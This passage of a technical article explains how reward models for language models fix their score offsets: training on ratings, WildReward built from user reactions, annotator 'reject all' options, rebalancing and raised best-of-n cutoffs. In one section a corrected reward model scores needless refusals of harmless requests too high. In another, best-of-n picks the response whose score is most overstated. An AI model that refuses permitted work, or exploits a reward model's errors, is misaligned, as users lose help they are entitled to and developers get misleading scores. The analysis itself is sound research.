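The shuffled version checks whether any target for the mean would help, perhaps by keeping the scores in a sensible range. All three learned from the same 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, each with four rated responses. The team repeated the experiment with two sizes of the language model Qwen3 and five random seeds, matching the starting parameters and the order of the data. They then selected the top 30 percent of the responses to 1,123 new prompts:

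| Model size | Target for the average | Average rating of selection | Same-prompt pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | None | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | None | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At the larger size, learning the correct averages improved the selection by 0.118 points (interval 0.072 to 0.160) over learning no averages. The gain appeared with every seed and at both sizes. A random selection would average 2.85 and a perfect one 3.81, so learning the correct averages raised the share of the possible improvement over random selection from 39 to 52 percent.

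The version without averages ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better at both sizes, so a developer who chose between these models by pair accuracy would pick the one that is worse for filtering.

A second experiment compared regression with Bradley–Terry training. The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs and used them to select HelpSteer responses. The regression model's selections averaged 3.22 and the Bradley–Terry model's averaged 3.04. When the models only had to pick the best of four responses to each prompt, the regression model led by 0.016 points, which could be due to chance. Its advantage therefore came mostly from comparing responses across prompts.

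Regression alone doesn't produce this advantage. Another version used the same kind of loss but replaced the ratings with 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one. The two labels in every pair therefore averaged 0.5, whether both responses were excellent or both useless. This version's selection averaged 3.05, about the same as the Bradley–Terry model's.

Average ratings can help in HelpSteer2 training even though ratings in that dataset hardly cluster by prompt. Some pairs still contain two good responses and others two bad ones, even if only by chance, and the average rating distinguishes these pairs in a way that a comparison can't. The HelpSteer2 model trained with correct averages also ranked pairs better than the versions with shuffled averages or none, so part of its lead over them may come from better ranking.

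Both experiments tested pooled selection, so they don't show whether training on ratings also gives a cutoff of 3 a fixed meaning.

### Learning from users' reactions

Ratings cost money, while chatbot users react to answers for free. Peng and colleagues built WildReward's training data from WildChat. They kept only English and Chinese conversations and removed requests that needed images or outside tools. The language model gpt-oss-120b then read each user's next message and judged how satisfied the user was with the previous response. After dropping cases without a clear reaction, the team had about 186,000 responses, each with the conversation before it and one of four labels:

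1. **Explicit rejection:** the user criticizes or rejects the response.
2. **Error correction:** the user points out a mistake or a missed requirement.
3. **Positive engagement:** the user builds on the response with clear interest or approval.
4. **Explicit satisfaction:** the user says thanks or reports that the problem is solved.

These labels have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. WildReward therefore learns three probabilities, namely that the label $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. For each response $x$, together with its conversation, the loss is

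$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P(y>k \mid x) + \mathbb{1}(y \le k)\log\big(1-P(y>k \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in parentheses holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the user reacted with positive engagement, label 3, and the model's three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The label is above 1 and 2 but not above 3, so the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.7 − log 0.8, or about 0.69. Raising all three probabilities for every response to a prompt changes the loss, so the offset is no longer free.

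The final score is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities, here 2.8. This is the expected label, and it counts every step equally. Two responses can therefore both score 2.5 even though one has a 40 percent chance of a positive reaction (probabilities 1, 0.4 and 0.1) and the other has a 70 percent chance (0.8, 0.7 and 0). The probability of a positive reaction, meaning a label above 2, has a clearer meaning than the score as a cutoff on satisfaction.

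Peng and colleagues also describe WildReward as well calibrated, because its predicted confidence differs from its actual accuracy by an average of 2.76 percentage points. That test uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and a curve the team first fitted to convert score gaps into probabilities, so it provides no evidence about the offset. The cross-conversation test described earlier is more relevant. WildReward did well on it, but the test labels were made by much the same procedure as its training labels.

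User reactions can be unfair to a response. People often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request, and a reward model trained on those complaints learns that refusing is bad. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for such cases among the negative labels and corrected 572 of them, about 0.3 percent of the data. They measured the effect on the 4-billion-parameter version of WildReward with pairs from RM-Bench:

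| Correct choice | With the 572 corrections | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful request | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Answer a harmless request | 72.0% | 97.0% |

This small correction had a large effect on refusals of harmful requests. It also made the model worse at scoring an answer above a needless refusal, so the corrected model may score refusals too high in general.

Positive reactions are scarce, and the team added about 12,310 by inference. If a user showed no clear reaction but gave positive feedback on a similar request within two turns, they counted the unclear reaction as positive. They checked 20 of these cases and agreed with 90 percent, but with so small a sample, the true error rate could be much higher than 10 percent.

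The labels also depend on which users express an opinion. In the WildChat sample described earlier, only about 6 percent of the clear reactions were positive. Counting users who expressed no opinion as satisfied would raise the share to 83 percent. More than 6 percent of the labels in WildReward's training data are positive, partly because of the added cases, but the predicted chance of a positive label still applies only to users who react clearly. That chance may be far below the chance that a typical user finds the response acceptable.

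### Letting annotators reject every response

The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines illustrate the "neither is valid" verdict with two wrong answers to a prompt that asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. Wang and colleagues discarded such verdicts, but Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose learning from them.

Their method treats rejection as one more choice, with a value of its own. The derivation has four steps:

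1. Let $u_i$ be the value to an annotator of response $i$, and let $C(x)$ be the value of rejecting all the responses to prompt $x$. Each value also has random noise added to it, and the annotator picks the option with the highest total.
2. Suppose the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer upper tail. The chance of picking an option is then the exponential of its value divided by the sum of the exponentials for all options, including rejection.
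3. Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^{C(x)}$ and writing $R_i = u_i - C(x)$ gives

$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

4. The ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{R_i}$, so

$$R_i = \log \frac{P(\text{choose } i)}{P(\text{reject all})}$$

The score $R_i$ is the log-odds of choosing the response over rejecting everything. At a score of 0, the two are equally likely.

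The Bradley–Terry model follows from the same assumption about noise. As *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains, the difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, which leads to the sigmoid rule. The only new element is the option to reject, and it fixes the offset. Suppose two responses score 1 and 0, and someone adds or subtracts 2 from both:

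| Scores | Choose the first | Choose the second | Reject both | First preferred, if the annotator chooses one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 73% |
| 3 and 2 | 70% | 26% | 4% | 73% |
| −1 and −2 | 24% | 9% | 67% | 73% |

The rows differ in their rejection rates, but ordinary comparisons would record only the last column, which is the same in every row. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice, so if annotators reject about 21 percent of such pairs, the first row has the lowest average loss.

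A score of 0 marks the same level of acceptability on every prompt, but not the same quality. Rho and Lee expect annotators to demand more of a factual answer than of a creative one, so $C(x)$ varies by prompt. The score is in effect relative to a reference, which is the annotator's standard. This standard doesn't automatically drop on prompts where language models do poorly, as the quality of a model-written reference response would, though annotators may become more lenient there. A developer who wants equal quality across prompts would need something else, such as ratings on a common scale.

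The wording of the option also affects what level of quality a score of 0 represents. Wang and colleagues told annotators to use theirs only for egregious failures. If they had trained on those judgments, a score of 0 would have separated useless responses from the rest, which is a much lower bar than most developers would set for "good enough".

Another problem is that similar responses shown together can get scores that are too low. Suppose annotators would accept a certain response half the time, so its score should be 0. If they see two identical copies, anyone who would reject one would reject both, so the rejection rate is still 50 percent. But the formula gives a rejection rate of one third for two responses that score 0, so training would have to lower both scores to −0.69 to match 50 percent. Rho and Lee acknowledge that their model assumes independent noise and consider this tolerable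 for responses to one prompt. However, responses from one language model are often similar, so a cutoff of zero could end up slightly too strict.

### Why rebalancing the data moves the zero point

Annotators may reject all responses in only a small share of cases. When one outcome is rare, developers often balance their data by repeating the rare cases or dropping some of the common ones. Rho and Lee warn against doing this here, because the rejection rate is what fixes the offset. Let $Q$ be the true share of cases with a given outcome and $H$ its share after rebalancing. Drawing on a 1977 result by the economists Charles Manski and Steven Lerman, they show that the learned score becomes

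$$R'_i = R_i + \log\frac{H_i}{Q_i} - \log\frac{H_0}{Q_0}$$

where the subscript 0 stands for rejection. Suppose annotators choose each of two responses in 45 percent of cases and reject both in 10 percent, and a developer resamples the data until each outcome makes up a third. The correction terms are log(0.333/0.45), or −0.30, and log(0.333/0.10), or 1.20, so every score falls by 1.5 points. A response that beats rejection 82 percent of the time now scores 0, and a cutoff at 0 would discard many acceptable responses.

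The mistake doesn't change the ranking, so a benchmark of same-prompt pairs would not reveal it. A developer who recorded the original shares could correct it by adding 1.5 to every score. This correction is impossible if the developer deleted all the rejections, as Wang and colleagues did, because $H_0$ is then 0 and its logarithm is undefined.

Rho and Lee suggest using the rejection rate as a diagnostic. If it is very high, the language model needs improvement. If it is very low, nearly everything is acceptable, and ordinary comparisons may be enough.

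### More samples, more false acceptances

Even with a well-placed zero, a cutoff can fail when many responses are sampled. Suppose every response to a hard prompt is unacceptable, and the reward model mistakenly scores 5 percent of them above 0. The chance that at least one bad response passes the cutoff is 5 percent with one sample and 1 − 0.95³², or 81 percent, with 32 independent samples. Best-of-n then picks the response with the largest error. On easier prompts, extra samples also produce good responses that can outscore the bad ones, so Rho and Lee limit their argument to hard prompts.

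They tested this on film reviews. A language model with 270 million parameters received the opening words of a review and had to continue it with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and a positive score counted as acceptable. They simulated an annotator instead of using people. For each choice, they added Gumbel noise to the scores of two continuations and to a score of 0 for rejecting both, then recorded the option with the highest total. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

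As the number of samples per prompt rose from 1 to 32, the average sentiment of the chosen reviews improved, but false acceptances rose from 104 to 210.

Rho and Lee's remedy raises the cutoff with the number of samples. They first collected scores on hard prompts, defined as those where the reward model accepted so few of 150 responses that the true acceptance rate was very probably below 5 percent. Let $F(r)$ be the share of these scores at or below $r$. For $N$ samples, they choose the cutoff $\tau_N$ so that

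$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

The left side is the chance that all $N$ responses fail the raised cutoff, and the right side is the chance that a single response fails a cutoff of 0. If 95 percent of single responses fail at 0, the cutoff for 32 samples must lie at about the 99.8th percentile. In the experiment, the cutoff rose from 0.26 for 4 samples to 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

The method also generates responses in batches. It writes 16, stops if the best one passes, and otherwise writes 16 more. Raised cutoffs make it a guardrail against bad responses, and a cutoff of 0 makes it a way to save time:

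| Method | Acceptable, accepted | Unacceptable, accepted | Acceptable, rejected | Unacceptable, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, cutoff 0 | 1,539 | 210 | 74 | 177 |
| Two batches of 16, raised cutoffs | 1,053 | 63 | 548 | 336 |
| Two batches of 16, cutoff 0 | 1,510 | 225 | 73 | 192 |

Each row adds up to 2,000 cases, although Rho and Lee describe a test set of 1,000 prompts.

The guardrail cut false acceptances by 70 percent, from 210 to 63. It also accepted 486 fewer good responses, about 3.3 for each bad one it avoided, and the share of acceptable responses that passed fell from 95.4 to 65.7 percent. The tradeoff might be worthwhile if a person can take over when the system declines to answer, but it would be a serious drawback for a chatbot without such a fallback. Rho and Lee did not compare the guardrail with ordinary best-of-32 at the same raised cutoff, so the gain may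 come from the stricter cutoff rather than the batches.

With a cutoff of 0, the batches reduced the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but false acceptances rose from 210 to 225.

The simulated annotator gave rejection the same value, 0, on every prompt, so the experiment did not test the hardest part of the problem, which is whether a reward model can learn standards that vary between prompts. The experiment also used the same standard for every choice, whereas real annotators disagree.

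### Different annotators, different standards

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate the reliability of a single annotator's ratings in HelpSteer2 by comparing them with the other annotators' ratings. Reliability was 0.62 for helpfulness and only 0.26 for coherence, where 1 would mean no random disagreement. Averaging several annotators' ratings reduces the noise but can hide real disagreement among them.

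*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes the usual approach of averaging the annotators' choice probabilities and fitting one score to the result. Suppose half of the annotators are strict and accept a response 5 percent of the time, while the other half are lenient and accept it 95 percent of the time. The average is 50 percent, so the response scores 0, the same as a second response that every annotator accepts half the time. If the next round of labelling has two strict annotators for every lenient one, the first response falls to about −0.6 and the second stays at 0, so no single change to the cutoff can correct for both.

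Training on many people's judgments makes a model less dependent on any one person's standard. Peng and colleagues found that reward models learned more when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. They measured this on pairs of responses to the same prompt, so it's unclear whether more users also make the offset more stable.

Annotators may also come to expect more as chatbots improve, so an answer rated 4 one year might be rated 3 the next. A reward model trained on the older ratings would keep the older standard until someone retrained it.

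Training on ratings also does not guarantee that a cutoff will accept a similar share of responses in a new dataset. In the transfer test described earlier, the share accepted rose more for each of the three models trained on ratings than for any of the three trained on pairs, though better responses in HelpSteer2 may explain part of the rise.

On unfamiliar prompts, a reward model has to extrapolate the offset. Ratings of everyday questions provide little information about how strictly people would judge legal advice, so the reward model may apply the same standard to both. Rho and Lee's cutoffs have an even narrower scope, because they come from the scores of one language model's responses to hard prompts in one dataset. A developer who changed the language model or the kind of prompt would have to recalibrate them.
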